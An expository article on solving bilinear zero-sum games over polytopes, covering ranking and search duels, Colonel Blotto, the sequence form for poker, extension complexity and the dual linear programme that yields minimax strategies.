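# Computing minimax equilibria in bilinear zero-sum games over polytopes, and how this relates to computing best responses

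## Zero-sum games whose strategies form a polytope

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Examples include two-player poker and a guard choosing where to patrol against a thief choosing where to strike, provided that the guard loses exactly what the thief takes. Solving such a game means finding, for each player, a strategy that maximises the payoff the player is guaranteed, whatever the opponent does. Linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, solves small games quickly. But in many games a player must choose a ranking, a route or a division of troops, and the number of such choices grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many of these games can still be written compactly, with each player picking a point in a polytope and the payoff linear in each player's point. Algorithms for games in this form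 often rely on the simpler task of finding a best response to a known opponent strategy.

### Mixed strategies, best responses and the value

A payoff matrix describes a finite zero-sum game. Without seeing each other's choices, player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the entry where they cross. Each row or column is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and players judge mixed strategies by expected payoff.

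*Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) begins with a game simple enough to solve mentally. A hider puts either one coin in his left hand or two coins in his right, and a chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. If the hider always makes the same choice, a chooser who notices wins at least one coin. If he instead uses his left hand with probability 2/3, the chooser expects 2/3 of a coin from either hand. The chooser can also pick left with probability 2/3, and then she expects 2/3 of a coin whatever the hider does. So neither player can expect a better result than 2/3 of a coin against an opponent who plays optimally.

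A best response to a given strategy is a reply with the highest expected payoff against it. Some best response is always pure, because the payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of its parts and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. A minimax strategy is one whose guaranteed payoff, meaning its payoff against the worst opponent for it, is as high as possible. (Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, writes max-min for the player who maximises and min-max for the one who minimises; much of the algorithmic literature uses one word for both.)

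John von Neumann proved the central theorem in 1928. Write x and y for the mixed strategies of players 1 and 2, and A for the payoff matrix, so that the expected payoff to player 1 is xᵀAy, the sum of all entries of A weighted by the probability that play lands on them. The minimax theorem states that there is a single number v with

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = v = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

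This number is the value of the game. Player 1 clearly cannot guarantee herself more than player 2 can hold her to. The theorem shows that the two amounts are equal, so a player loses nothing by announcing the probabilities of a minimax strategy in advance. A pair of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best response to the other, exactly when both are minimax strategies. Von Stengel adds in *Equilibrium Computation in Games* that equilibria in zero-sum games are exchangeable, meaning that any minimax strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any minimax strategy of the other. Each player's strategy can therefore be computed separately.

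### When the matrix is too large to write down

Linear programming solves a matrix game in time polynomial in the size of the matrix, but the matrix can be too large to write down. *Dueling algorithms* (Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) considers two search engines that each rank the same n pages. A user wants one page, drawn from a known distribution, and prefers the engine that ranks it higher. The input is n probabilities, but each engine has n! possible rankings, so for 20 pages the matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rows and as many columns.

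In the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921, two commanders divide their troops among battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. There are (n+k−1 choose k−1) ways to spread n troops over k battlefields (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016, *From Duels to Battlefields*), or roughly 4.3 trillion for 100 troops and 10 battlefields. The usual linear programme has one variable for each of a player's pure strategies and one constraint for each of the opponent's, so it has exponentially many of both.

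Games in which a player chooses a route can also have too many strategies to list. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models police who place checkpoints on roads and an attacker who travels to a target. In a fully connected network of 20 junctions, which is smaller than real road networks, the police can place five checkpoints in about 2 billion ways and the attacker has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ routes.

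A zero-sum game can have a short description and still be intractable. Immorlica and colleagues cite earlier work on games whose payoffs a small circuit can compute. Solving these games exactly is EXP-hard in general, which rules out any polynomial-time method, and approximating them is also hard. Tractability requires some further structure. The ranking and troop-allocation games have it because their payoffs are linear in a modest number of probabilities, such as the chance that a given page lands in a given position. In the checkpoint game, the payoff is not linear in the probabilities of covering each road, and Jain and colleagues prove that finding a best response is NP-hard for either player, so a polynomial-time method for that task is unlikely.

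### Bilinear games

A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Its corners are its vertices, and its flat sides of the highest dimension are its facets, each of which corresponds to one necessary inequality. The numbers of vertices and facets can differ enormously. A cube in 50 dimensions has 100 facets and more than 10¹⁵ vertices, so 100 inequalities describe it completely, but listing its vertices would be impractical.

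In a bilinear zero-sum game, player 1 picks a point x in a polytope X, player 2 picks a point y in a polytope Y, and player 1 receives xᵀMy while player 2 loses the same amount. The game is called bilinear because the payoff is linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. *Bilinear Games* (Garg, Jiang and Mehta, 2011) defined the wider class in which each player has a separate payoff matrix, and the zero-sum case is the one where the two matrices sum to zero. An ordinary matrix game is the special case where X and Y are the sets of all probability vectors.

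The vertices stand for pure strategies and the other points for mixtures. To see why a point can do this, suppose that player 1 plays vertex u with probability p(u). Against y her expected payoff is

Σ p(u) · uᵀMy = (Σ p(u) · u)ᵀMy,

because the payoff is linear. The right-hand side contains only the average of the vertices, weighted by their probabilities, and that average is one point of X. Conversely, every point of a polytope is some average of its vertices, so every point of X is a strategy that a player could carry out. The bilinear game is thus the same game as the enormous matrix game with one row per vertex of X and one column per vertex of Y. The minimax theorem carries over to it, with x ranging over X and y over Y.

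Usually the coordinates of the point are probabilities of simple events, called marginals. Suppose two guards protect four sites. They might toss a coin to choose between covering sites 1 and 2 and covering sites 3 and 4, or between sites 1 and 3 and sites 2 and 4. Both plans cover each site with probability 1/2, so they have the same marginals, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), and a thief who strikes a single site does equally well against either. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* that replacing a distribution by its average point loses information in this way, but that the loss is worthwhile because it removes the need to write down exponentially many probabilities. For Colonel Blotto, Ahmadinejad and colleagues use as coordinates the probability of placing exactly j troops on battlefield i, which gives 1,010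 coordinates for 100 troops and 10 battlefields.

This works only if the payoff is linear in the marginals. If the thief's route passes through both site 1 and site 2, the first plan catches him half the time and the second always catches him, though the marginals are identical. Jain and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier method for planning checkpoints, which treated the sum of the marginals along a route as the chance of capture. In their example, three parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, a single road leads on from there to a target worth H, and the police have two checkpoints. Whenever one checkpoint is on the last road, the other is on one of the parallel roads, so the sum counts some captures twice. The method's plan loses more than H/6, while a plan that always blocks the last road and one parallel road at random loses at most 2/3, so the method's error grows without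 limit as H grows. *Layered Graph Security Games*, which studies contests whose strategies are paths through a graph, gives a polynomial-time solution for linear payoffs, but with all-or-nothing payoffs even a best response can be intractable.

The polytope must also contain exactly the marginals that some mixture produces. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, stress this for Blotto with divisible troops, where expected payoffs depend only on the marginals but every draw has to respect the budget. Suppose a commander has two troops and two battlefields. Always sending one troop to the second battlefield, and zero or two to the first with equal probability, uses two troops on average. Each battlefield's marginal looks reasonable on its own, but no strategy has both because every draw would use one or three troops.

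When both conditions hold, this form includes many kinds of games. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) lists Bayesian games, in which players hold private information; network congestion games, in which strategies are flows on a graph; and extensive-form games such as poker, in which players move in turn and may not see everything.

### A best response maximises a linear function

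When player 2's strategy y is known, player 1's payoff is c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … , where c = My is a fixed list of numbers. A best response for player 1 is any point of X that maximises this sum. Finding one therefore means maximising a linear function over a polytope, and the maximum always occurs at some vertex, possibly at several. Player 2 instead minimises a linear function over Y, which differs only by a sign. In Blotto, c assigns a score to each number of troops on each battlefield, and a best response is a feasible allocation with the highest total score. A routine that returns a best response to any given strategy is called a best-response oracle.

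Payoffs often include an extra term that depends on only one player's strategy. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, writes the defender's payoff as xᵀAy + α·y, where α is a fixed vector. This can be written as xᵀMy by giving every x one more coordinate, fixed at 1, and forming M by adding α to A as an extra row. The new row contributes exactly α·y, and the polytope keeps the same shape in a space with one more dimension. The extra term does not affect player 1's best response, since she cannot change it, but it does matter to player 2.

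Strategies in extensive-form games already have such a coordinate. Each entry of a strategy vector is the product of the probabilities the player assigns to the moves in one of their own sequences, so the entry for the empty sequence is always 1. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) uses this entry to write maps with a constant term as linear maps.

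### Three targets and one guard

A small game illustrates all of this. A defender covers one of three targets, and an attacker strikes one. The defender loses nothing if the struck target is covered, and otherwise loses 1, 2 or 3 for a strike on target 1, 2 or 3 respectively. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The table gives the defender's loss.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
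|---|---|---|---|
| Cover 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cover 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cover 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Let x be the coverage probabilities and y the attack probabilities. The defender is player 1, so her payoff is the negative of her loss:

x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + 3x₃y₃ − (y₁ + 2y₂ + 3y₃).

This has Xu's form, with 1, 2, 3 on the diagonal of A and α = (−1, −2, −3). Adding the coordinate fixed at 1 gives a four-row matrix M whose last row is (−1, −2, −3).

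The solution is for the defender to cover the targets with probabilities (0, 0.4, 0.6) and for the attacker to attack them with probabilities (0, 0.6, 0.4), which gives the defender an expected loss of 1.2. If she plays this strategy, she expects to lose 1 × 1 = 1 from an attack on target 1, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from an attack on target 2, and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from an attack on target 3, so her expected loss is never more than 1.2. If the attacker plays his, she expects to lose 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 when she covers target 1, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 when she covers target 2, and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 when she covers target 3, so her expected loss is never less than 1.2. Because these two bounds are equal, both strategies are minimax and the value of the game to the defender is −1.2.

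The numbers come from the method that Karlin and Peres call equalising payoffs, in which each player makes the other indifferent among the actions the other uses. Equalising the loss at targets 2 and 3 requires 2(1 − x₂) = 3(1 − x₃), and with x₂ + x₃ = 1 this gives x₂ = 0.4 and x₃ = 0.6. Equalising all three would put the common loss at 12/11, which is more than target 1 is worth, so the defender would have to cover target 1 with negative probability. She therefore leaves it uncovered, and the attacker does not choose it because attacking it yields only 1, compared with an expected 1.2 at either of the other targets.

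An exact minimax strategy guarantees the value of the game, and an ε-minimax strategy guarantees a payoff within ε of it. Coverage of (0, 0.35, 0.65) loses at most 1.3, when the attacker chooses target 2, so it is 0.1-minimax. Covering each target with probability 1/3 can lose 2, so it is 0.8-minimax. Because ε measures payoff rather than distance between strategies, an ε-minimax strategy may be some distance from any exact one. If both players use ε-minimax strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching, because each player's guarantee is within ε of the same value. An ε-best response is a reply whose payoff is within ε of the best reply's payoff.

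The example also shows how far a best response can be from a minimax strategy. Always covering target 2 is a best response to the attacker's equilibrium strategy, since it loses 1.2 and no other strategy loses less. But if the defender commits to it, an attacker who learns of this will strike target 3, and the defender will lose 3. The defender's minimax strategy here is not a vertex, so one call to an oracle that returns only pure strategies, which are vertices, cannot produce it, even if the oracle is given the attacker's exact equilibrium strategy.

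Computing best responses to many different opponents might work better than computing just one. This raises the question of whether an efficient method for best responses yields an efficient method for equilibria, even on polytopes too complicated to list. The converse question is whether a routine that returns minimax strategies for every payoff matrix over a given polytope can be used to find best responses, that is, to maximise any linear function over that polytope. Xu observed in 2016 that Immorlica and colleagues had gone from best responses to equilibria without considering the converse. If the converse always holds, equilibria are hard to compute whenever best responses are. If it does not, there may be games that a computer can solve even though it cannot efficiently find the best response to an arbitrary opponent.

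## Turning a combinatorial game into a compact bilinear game

Few games start out as two polytopes and a payoff matrix. Players may choose rankings, search procedures or ways to play a hand of cards. Converting such a game to bilinear form means choosing which probabilities to use as coordinates, finding the inequalities they satisfy, and working out how to turn a solution into a strategy a player can carry out. Immorlica and colleagues organised this work into four requirements and applied them to a family of games they call duels.

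### Duels and the four requirements

A duel starts from an ordinary optimisation problem with some uncertainty in it. Two players pick solutions s and t without seeing each other's choice. Chance then draws an item ω from a known distribution p. Solution s has cost c(s, ω) on that item, and the player with the lower cost wins, however small the difference. If a tie counts as half a win, player 1's expected payoff is

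v(s, t) = Pr[c(s, ω) < c(t, ω)] + ½ Pr[c(s, ω) = c(t, ω)].

In the contest between search engines, ω is the page a user wants and c is its position in the ranking. The two payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting ½ from each makes the game zero-sum without changing the optimal strategies. Both players have the same options, so the value in the original payoffs is ½, and a minimax strategy wins at least half the time against any opponent, with ties counted as above.

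To solve such a game as a compact bilinear game, one needs:

1. a map φ, easy to compute, that sends each pure strategy s to a point φ(s) with a modest number of coordinates;
2. a matrix M such that v(s, t) = φ(s)ᵀMφ(t) for every pair of pure strategies;
3. polynomially many linear inequalities that describe the polytope X, the set of all averages of the points φ(s);
4. a rounding procedure, which takes any point of X and draws a random pure strategy whose average is that point.

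The map and the matrix define the bilinear game. The inequalities allow a single linear programme to solve it, and the rounding procedure allows a player to carry out the solution. Rounding is needed because every point of X is by definition a mixture of pure strategies, but the definition does not identify the mixture. Immorlica and colleagues remark that the map and matrix are often straightforward, and that most of the difficulty lies in the inequalities and the rounding.

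### Ranking

For rankings of n items, all four pieces are available. We can represent a ranking by an n × n table with a 1 in row i and column j if item i is in position j, and a 0 otherwise. For a random ranking, the average table has entries x(i, j), the probability that item i lands in position j. These entries are nonnegative. Each row sums to 1 because every item lands somewhere, and each column sums to 1 because every position holds one item. A table with these properties is a doubly stochastic matrix. For 20 pages, this gives 400 inequalities and 40 equations.

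If the opponent's table is y, player 1's payoff is

Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ x(i, j) · (½ y(i, j) + Σₖ﹥ⱼ y(i, k)).

When player 1 puts item i in position j, she wins if the opponent puts it further down and ties if he puts it in the same position. The players randomise independently, so each term of the expected payoff contains the product of one entry of x and one of y. If the opponent puts item i in position k, the corresponding entry of M is therefore p(i) when k > j and p(i)/2 when k = j. All other entries are 0.

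Every matrix that satisfies the inequalities is a mixture of rankings. This is the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, and its proof also gives the rounding procedure. Starting from a doubly stochastic matrix, the procedure picks one positive entry in each row so that no two share a column. Hall's marriage theorem guarantees that this is possible, because any k rows hold a total probability of k and no column holds more than 1, so the positive entries in those rows span at least k columns. The chosen entries form a ranking, and the smallest of them is its weight. Subtracting this weight from all the chosen entries reduces at least one of them to 0 and keeps all row and column sums equal to one another, so the procedure can repeat until every entry is 0, which takes at most n² rounds.

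Here is a small case:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The diagonal is a valid choice, and its smallest entry is 0.2, so the ranking (1, 2, 3) gets weight 0.2. From the remainder, (2, 1, 3) can get weight 0.5, and (1, 3, 2) gets the last 0.3. The player draws one of the three rankings with these probabilities. Picking the entries in a different order can give a different mixture with the same marginals.

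Now suppose three items are equally likely. The classic greedy ranking, from most to least probable, minimises the expected position of the wanted item. All orders tie here, so let the greedy player choose (1, 2, 3). An opponent who plays (2, 3, 1) moves items 2 and 3 up one place each and puts item 1 last, so he wins with probability 2/3. That order loses in the same way to (3, 1, 2), which loses to (1, 2, 3), as in rock-paper-scissors.

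A uniformly random order has 1/3 in every cell. If the opponent puts the drawn item in position j, the random order ranks it higher with probability (j − 1)/3 and ties with probability 1/3. Counting a tie as half a win, the random order scores 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6 for j = 1, 2 or 3. Any ranking the opponent picks uses each position once, and the items are equally likely to be drawn, so the random order averages 1/2 against every opponent and is minimax. Choosing uniformly among only three of the six orders, (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2), produces the same table.

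### How badly the classic algorithms lose

The shift that defeats the greedy order works for any number of items. With n equally likely items, moving greedy's first item to the bottom raises every other item by one place, so greedy loses with probability 1 − 1/n, or 95% of the time for 20 items. This does not depend on ties in the probabilities, since a tiny change to p makes the greedy order unique and hardly affects that probability. For any distribution in which greedy's top item has probability below ½, greedy loses to this shift more than half the time.

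Immorlica and colleagues ask the same question of other textbook algorithms. They measure the payoff of the best reply to each algorithm, on a distribution that is bad for that algorithm.

| Duel | Classic algorithm | Payoff of the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | most probable item first | 1 − 1/n |
| Racing | route with the shortest expected time | as close to 1 as one likes |
| Hiring, same candidates | pass over the first n/e, then hire the next one better than all so far | between 0.51 and 0.82 |
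| Compression | Huffman code | between 2/3 and 3/4 |
| Binary search, equally likely items | always query the middle item | 5/8 in the limit of many items |

In the racing duel, each player chooses a route, and whoever arrives first wins. Suppose one road always takes 0.005 hours, and another takes no time with probability 0.99 and an hour otherwise. The first road is faster on average, but a driver who takes it loses 99% of races against a driver who takes the second.

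The other algorithms do better because a search tree can find only a few items in its first few queries. Binary search over seven sorted items finds them after 3, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2 and 3 queries. An opponent whose tree takes 2, 1, 3, 4, 2, 4 and 3 queries wins on three items, ties on two and loses on two, for a payoff of 4/7 with ties counted as half. Any tree finds at most one item on the first query, two on the second and four on the third. Even an opponent who could assign query counts freely within those limits would get at most 4/7, so no tree does better against binary search.

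A compression duel works similarly, with shorter codes closer to the root of a tree. For items with probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, one Huffman tree assigns depths 1, 2, 3 and 3. A tree with depths 3, 1, 2 and 3 beats it on the second and third items and ties on the fourth, for a payoff of 7/12, and the payoff approaches 2/3 in longer versions of the example. If every probability is a power of ½, however, the Huffman code is a minimax strategy. In the hiring duel, 0.82 is 1 − 1/(2e) rounded up, because the classic rule hires the best candidate with probability close to 1/e, and in those cases an opponent can at best tie.

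An algorithm that loses a duel is not necessarily worse for its users, and Immorlica and colleagues left open whether competition helps or harms users in general. In racing, the harm can be unlimited. If one road always takes a small time δ and another takes no time with probability 3/4 and an hour otherwise, both players choose the second, which is faster with probability 3/4. Their expected time is then a quarter of an hour, however small δ is. *Price of Competition and Dueling Games* (2016) measures the loss by the ratio of users' welfare under minimax play to the best achievable welfare. In compression duels with a general valuation of depths, this ratio can be arbitrarily close to 0.

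### Binary search as a flow

In the binary search duel, each player chooses a binary search tree, and whoever finds a random item in fewer queries wins. The natural coordinates are the probabilities that each item is at each depth, and the payoff formula is the one for rankings with depth in place of position. However, requiring that every item has a depth and no depth is overfull does not give the right polytope. With three items, a table that always puts item 1 at depth 1 and items 2 and 3 at depth 2 meets both requirements, but no search tree matches it, because items 2 and 3 both lie to the right of item 1 and only one of them can be its right child.

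To exclude such tables, Immorlica and colleagues add variables that track what the searcher knows. Each state records that the item lies between i and j and that the searcher has made r queries. One unit of flow, representing total probability, starts at the state where the item could be any of the items. At each state the player divides the incoming flow among the possible queries. After a query to item k, the flow splits three ways, according to whether the item is k, to its left or to its right, in proportions that Bayes' rule determines from the known p. Flow must be nonnegative, be conserved, and split in these proportions after each query, and these constraints are all linear. There are roughly n³ states with at most n queries each, so the description has polynomial size. The flow that ends at "item k found on query r" equals p(k) times the probability that k has depth r, so dividing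 by p(k) recovers the table used in the payoff.

Suppose the three items are equally likely and the player sends half the flow to a query of item 2 and a quarter each to items 1 and 3. The search succeeds for a third of the quarter sent to item 1, so 1/12 of the flow ends there. Dividing this by 1/3, the probability of item 1, gives 1/4, the probability that item 1 is at the root. The remaining 1/6 moves to the state "item 2 or 3, one query used", where the player must split it again.

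For the rounding, the player draws one query in advance for each state, with probability proportional to the flow. These choices fix a whole search tree. Each item's depth then has the distribution given by the flow, for two reasons. The query count always rises, so a search reaches any state at most once, and drawing the query in advance is equivalent to drawing it on arrival. Choosing the target item at the start also gives the same odds at each query as splitting the flow by Bayes' rule. Ahmadinejad and colleagues later showed that one can solve both the ranking and the binary search duels through best responses, without writing the inequalities.

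### Hiring and game trees

In the independent hiring duel, two employers each interview a separate pool of n candidates in random order. They learn only how each candidate compares with the earlier ones, and must hire or reject on the spot. The employer with the better hire wins. A strategy gives the probability of hiring in round i if the candidate is the j-th best so far. The payoff is not linear in these probabilities, because the probability of hiring in round 5, for example, is a product that includes the probability of not hiring in each earlier round.

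The remedy is to make the products themselves the variables. Let h(i, j) be the overall probability that the employer reaches round i, meets the j-th best so far and hires. Let q(i) be the probability of reaching round i. Then

q(1) = 1, q(i + 1) = q(i) − Σⱼ h(i, j), and 0 ≤ h(i, j) ≤ q(i)/i,

where the last bound holds because the newest candidate is equally likely to have any of the i relative ranks. These conditions describe all strategies, using about n²/2 variables h. Rounding is division: on reaching round i and meeting the j-th best so far, hire with probability i · h(i, j)/q(i). The entries of M come from counting. The j-th best of the first i candidates is the r-th best overall with probability

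(r−1 choose j−1)(n−r choose i−j) / (n choose i),

and, since the pools are independent, multiplying two such numbers and summing over ranks gives the chance that one hire beats the other.

The same trick works for poker and other extensive-form games. Romanovskii published it in 1962, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed it in 1994 into the sequence form, now the standard method. In a game tree with hidden information, a player's decision points are grouped into information sets, each containing positions she cannot tell apart. The variables are again products of probabilities, one for each sequence of her own moves. Von Stengel's slides *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* give the linear equations that link them, starting with x(∅) = 1 for the empty sequence. If her first decision is between L and R, then x(L) + x(R) = x(∅). If after L she later chooses between a and b, then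 x(La) + x(Lb) = x(L), and so on through the tree. The payoff is xᵀAy, where the entry of A for a pair of sequences is the sum of the payoffs at the ends of the game that the pair leads to, each weighted by the probability of the chance moves involved. To play a sequence-form strategy, a player who has reached the later decision picks a with probability x(La)/x(L).

A player who receives one of the 1,326 possible two-card hands and must bet or fold has 2¹³²⁶ pure strategies, since each one fixes a decision for every hand, but only 2,653 sequences. The equations rely on perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did, so each information set follows exactly one of the player's own sequences. According to *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018), some condition of this kind is necessary to guarantee a polynomial-time solution. Recent work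 often starts from the sequence form. For example, *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* defines an extensive-form game as one whose players choose points in sequence-form polytopes.

### Extra variables

The search duel's payoff depends only on the flow that reaches the end points, and the other flow variables keep the inequalities few and simple. This is an extended formulation: a polytope Q in more dimensions whose projection is the original polytope P. The game remains bilinear over Q, because if π is the matrix of the projection, each x in P equals πz for some z in Q, and so xᵀMy = zᵀ(πᵀM)y. An extended formulation also makes it easy to test whether a point belongs to P. As *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) explains, one fixes the original coordinates and runs a linear programme to check whether any values of the extra variables satisfy the constraints.

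*Markovian protocols and an upper bound on the extension complexity of the matching polytope* (Szusterman, 2026) gives an example close to the ranking duel. Suppose that payoffs depended only on each page's average position. A strategy would then need n coordinates, one per page, and the polytope would be the permutahedron. It has 2ⁿ − 2 facets, one for each nonempty proper subset of the pages, because the average positions of any k pages must sum to at least 1 + 2 + … + k. For 20 pages that is 1,048,574 inequalities. But every point in the permutahedron can be obtained from a doubly stochastic matrix by averaging the positions in each row, weighted by its entries, so 400 inequalities suffice with the matrix entries as extra variables. A construction by Goemans reduces the number further, to order n log n.

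The extension complexity of P is the smallest number of inequalities in any extended formulation of P. For the polytope of n × n doubly stochastic matrices it is n², so the description used in the ranking duel already has as few inequalities as possible.

### Where short descriptions run out

Suppose a player chooses a perfect matching, which pairs up all n nodes of a network, and the payoff is linear in the probability that each pair is matched. Edmonds showed in 1965 how to find the perfect matching with the highest total weight in polynomial time, so the player can compute best responses. He also exactly described the polytope of achievable pair probabilities. The probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1 at each node, and for each of the exponentially many sets U with an odd number of nodes, the pairs with one end in U must have total probability at least 1, because at least one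 node in U must be matched outside U.

A polytope with exponentially many facets can still have a small extended formulation. The polytope of spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect all n nodes without a loop, also has exponentially many facets, but it has an extended formulation with about n³ inequalities. Rothvoss (2013), in *The matching polytope has exponential extension complexity*, proved that every extended formulation of the perfect matching polytope needs 2^Ω(n) inequalities, a number that grows exponentially in n.

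Rothvoss's proof uses a theorem of Yannakakis about slack tables. For the matching polytope, the table has a row for every odd set U and a column for every matching, and each entry is the slack, which is one less than the number of matched pairs with exactly one member in U. Yannakakis showed that the extension complexity of a polytope equals the smallest number of simple non-negative tables that add up to its slack table, where a simple table is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. The non-zero entries of a simple table form a rectangle, meaning a set of rows crossed with a set of columns. About n⁴ rectangles, one for each choice of two pairs, are enough to cover the positive entries of the matching table. But an entry with slack k then lies in k(k + 1)/2 rectangles, when the contributions should add up to k. Rothvoss showed that this excess is unavoidable. Any rectangle that avoids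 the zeros and covers a non-negligible share of the small entries covers far too many of the large ones, so each rectangle can account for only an exponentially small part of the table.

Rothvoss also considered polytopes that contain all matchings, perfect or not, and exceed the true polytope by a factor of at most 1 + ε. They need a number of inequalities exponential in the smaller of 1/ε and n, so an error of 1/n still requires exponentially many, though a fixed error might not. Szusterman lowered the upper bound for the polytope of all matchings from about 2ⁿ to about n³ · 1.5ⁿ, which is still exponential. Games over matchings therefore need a method that works from best responses, and such a method solves the matching duel.

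Rankings are perfect matchings between items and positions, and a small restriction on which rankings are allowed can make a short description impossible. For example, suppose some item–position pairs are colored red and only rankings that use an odd number of red pairs are allowed. Jia, Svensson and Yuan proved that the resulting polytope has exponential extension complexity in general. Nägele, Nöbel and Zenklusen (2026) show in *On the Complexity of the Odd-Red Bipartite Perfect Matching Polytope* that any exact description of it needs constraints with large and varied coefficients.

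*Two Linear Programs are Better than One* (Black, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) gives polytopes P that have no short description but over which two short linear programmes can compute a best response. The method uses polytopes Q and R such that adding any point of P to any point of Q gives exactly the points of R. The maximum of a linear function over P is then its maximum over R minus its maximum over Q. For one family of polytopes built from networks on n nodes, P has exponential extension complexity, while Q and R together need only on the order of n⁸ inequalities. Nobody knows whether the matching polytope has a pair Q and R with short descriptions. Describing the players' strategy sets X and Y jointly does not avoid the need for a short description of each, because X is a projection of X × Y, so a short description of the product would give one for X. This holds even though *Unbounded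 savings in the extension complexity of Cartesian products* (Liu, 2026) showed that X × Y can need fewer inequalities than X and Y do separately.

For some games, it is unclear whether the polytope can be handled efficiently. In the compression duel, the map and the payoff matrix are easy to write, but Immorlica and colleagues knew no efficient way to tell whether given depth probabilities come from a mixture of trees, and no way to round them. Kaibel and Pashkovich (2010), in *Constructing Extended Formulations from Reflection Relations*, had already found an extended formulation with about n log n inequalities for the averages of depth vectors, a polytope with 2^Ω(n log n) facets. But this polytope records only each item's average depth, and the duel's payoff depends on the full distribution. For example, against an opponent who puts an item at depth 2 or 3 with equal probability, always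 putting it at depth 2 has a payoff of 3/4, while putting it at depth 1 or 3 with equal probability has a payoff of 5/8, although the average depth is the same. Because they lacked an efficient description of the full distributions, Immorlica and colleagues solve the duel approximately, using approximate best responses.

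## Solving the game with one linear programme

If both polytopes have short descriptions, one linear programme of polynomial size finds an exact minimax strategy. The textbook programme for matrix games is not short enough. Written for a bilinear game, it is

maximise v subject to x ∈ X and xᵀMy ≥ v for every vertex y of Y,

where v is the payoff that player 1 guarantees herself. Player 1's strategy is now a point with few coordinates, but the programme still has one constraint for each of the opponent's pure strategies.

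### Replacing the opponent's problem with its dual

Suppose that player 1 has fixed x. Player 2 then wants to minimise c·y over Y, where c = Mᵀx, and this is an ordinary linear programme. Let Y be the set of points that satisfy the inequalities wᵢ·y ≥ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m′. To prove that player 2 cannot push the payoff below some number, we can add up these inequalities with suitable weights. If λ₁, λ₂, … are nonnegative numbers for which Σ λᵢwᵢ = c, then every y in Y satisfies

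c·y = Σ λᵢ(wᵢ·y) ≥ Σ λᵢbᵢ.

Each such list λ gives a lower bound on what player 1 receives. Finding the λ with the highest bound is a linear programme, the dual of player 2's problem. The highest bound equals player 2's minimum, by the strong duality theorem of linear programming.

This turns player 1's problem into a single maximisation. She originally had to maximise over x the result of a minimisation over y, which is not a linear programme. Once a maximisation over λ replaces the minimisation, she can choose x and λ together:

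maximise Σ λᵢbᵢ subject to x ∈ X, Σ λᵢwᵢ = Mᵀx, and λ ≥ 0.

Everything here is linear, because x and λ are never multiplied together.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that the maximum, α, is the value v of the game and that any maximising x is a minimax strategy. Take a maximising pair x and λ. By the inequality above, x guarantees player 1 at least α, and no strategy guarantees more than v, so α ≤ v. Conversely, let x be any minimax strategy. The minimum of xᵀMy over Y is then v, so by strong duality some λ ≥ 0 satisfies Σ λᵢwᵢ = Mᵀx and Σ λᵢbᵢ = v. This pair meets the constraints, so α ≥ v. Hence α = v, and any maximising x is minimax because it guarantees v.

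Immorlica and colleagues omit the constraint λ ≥ 0 from their printed programme, although their proof relies on it. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so a negative λᵢ invalidates the lower bound. Suppose that Y is the interval from 0 to 1, described by y ≥ 0 and −y ≥ −1, and that player 1 receives y whatever she does. The value of the game is 0. Without the sign constraint, however, λ = (−999, −1000) satisfies the equation λ₁ − λ₂ = 1 and gives an objective of 1000, and more negative multipliers make the objective arbitrarily large. A multiplier can have either sign only when its constraint in the description of Y is an equation, because an equation remains true when both sides are multiplied by any number.

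For an ordinary matrix game, the method gives the textbook programme. Y is the set of probability vectors, defined by one equation, Σ yⱼ = 1, with a free multiplier u, and one inequality yⱼ ≥ 0 per column, with a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0. The constraint becomes u + λⱼ = (Mᵀx)ⱼ, which is equivalent to (Mᵀx)ⱼ ≥ u, and the objective is u. Dualising gives no smaller a programme here than listing the vertices of Y, because this polytope has as many facets as vertices.

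### Size and exactness

Let x have n coordinates and y have n′, and let m inequalities describe X and m′ describe Y. The programme then has n + m′ variables. Its constraints are the m inequalities for X, n′ equations and m′ sign conditions. None of these numbers depends on how many vertices either polytope has.

In the ranking duel, Y consists of the doubly stochastic matrices, so the multipliers are a number aᵢ for each item and a number dₖ for each position. Player 1 maximises Σ aᵢ + Σ dₖ subject to

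p(i) · (x(i, 1) + … + x(i, k−1) + ½ x(i, k)) ≥ aᵢ + dₖ for every item i and position k.

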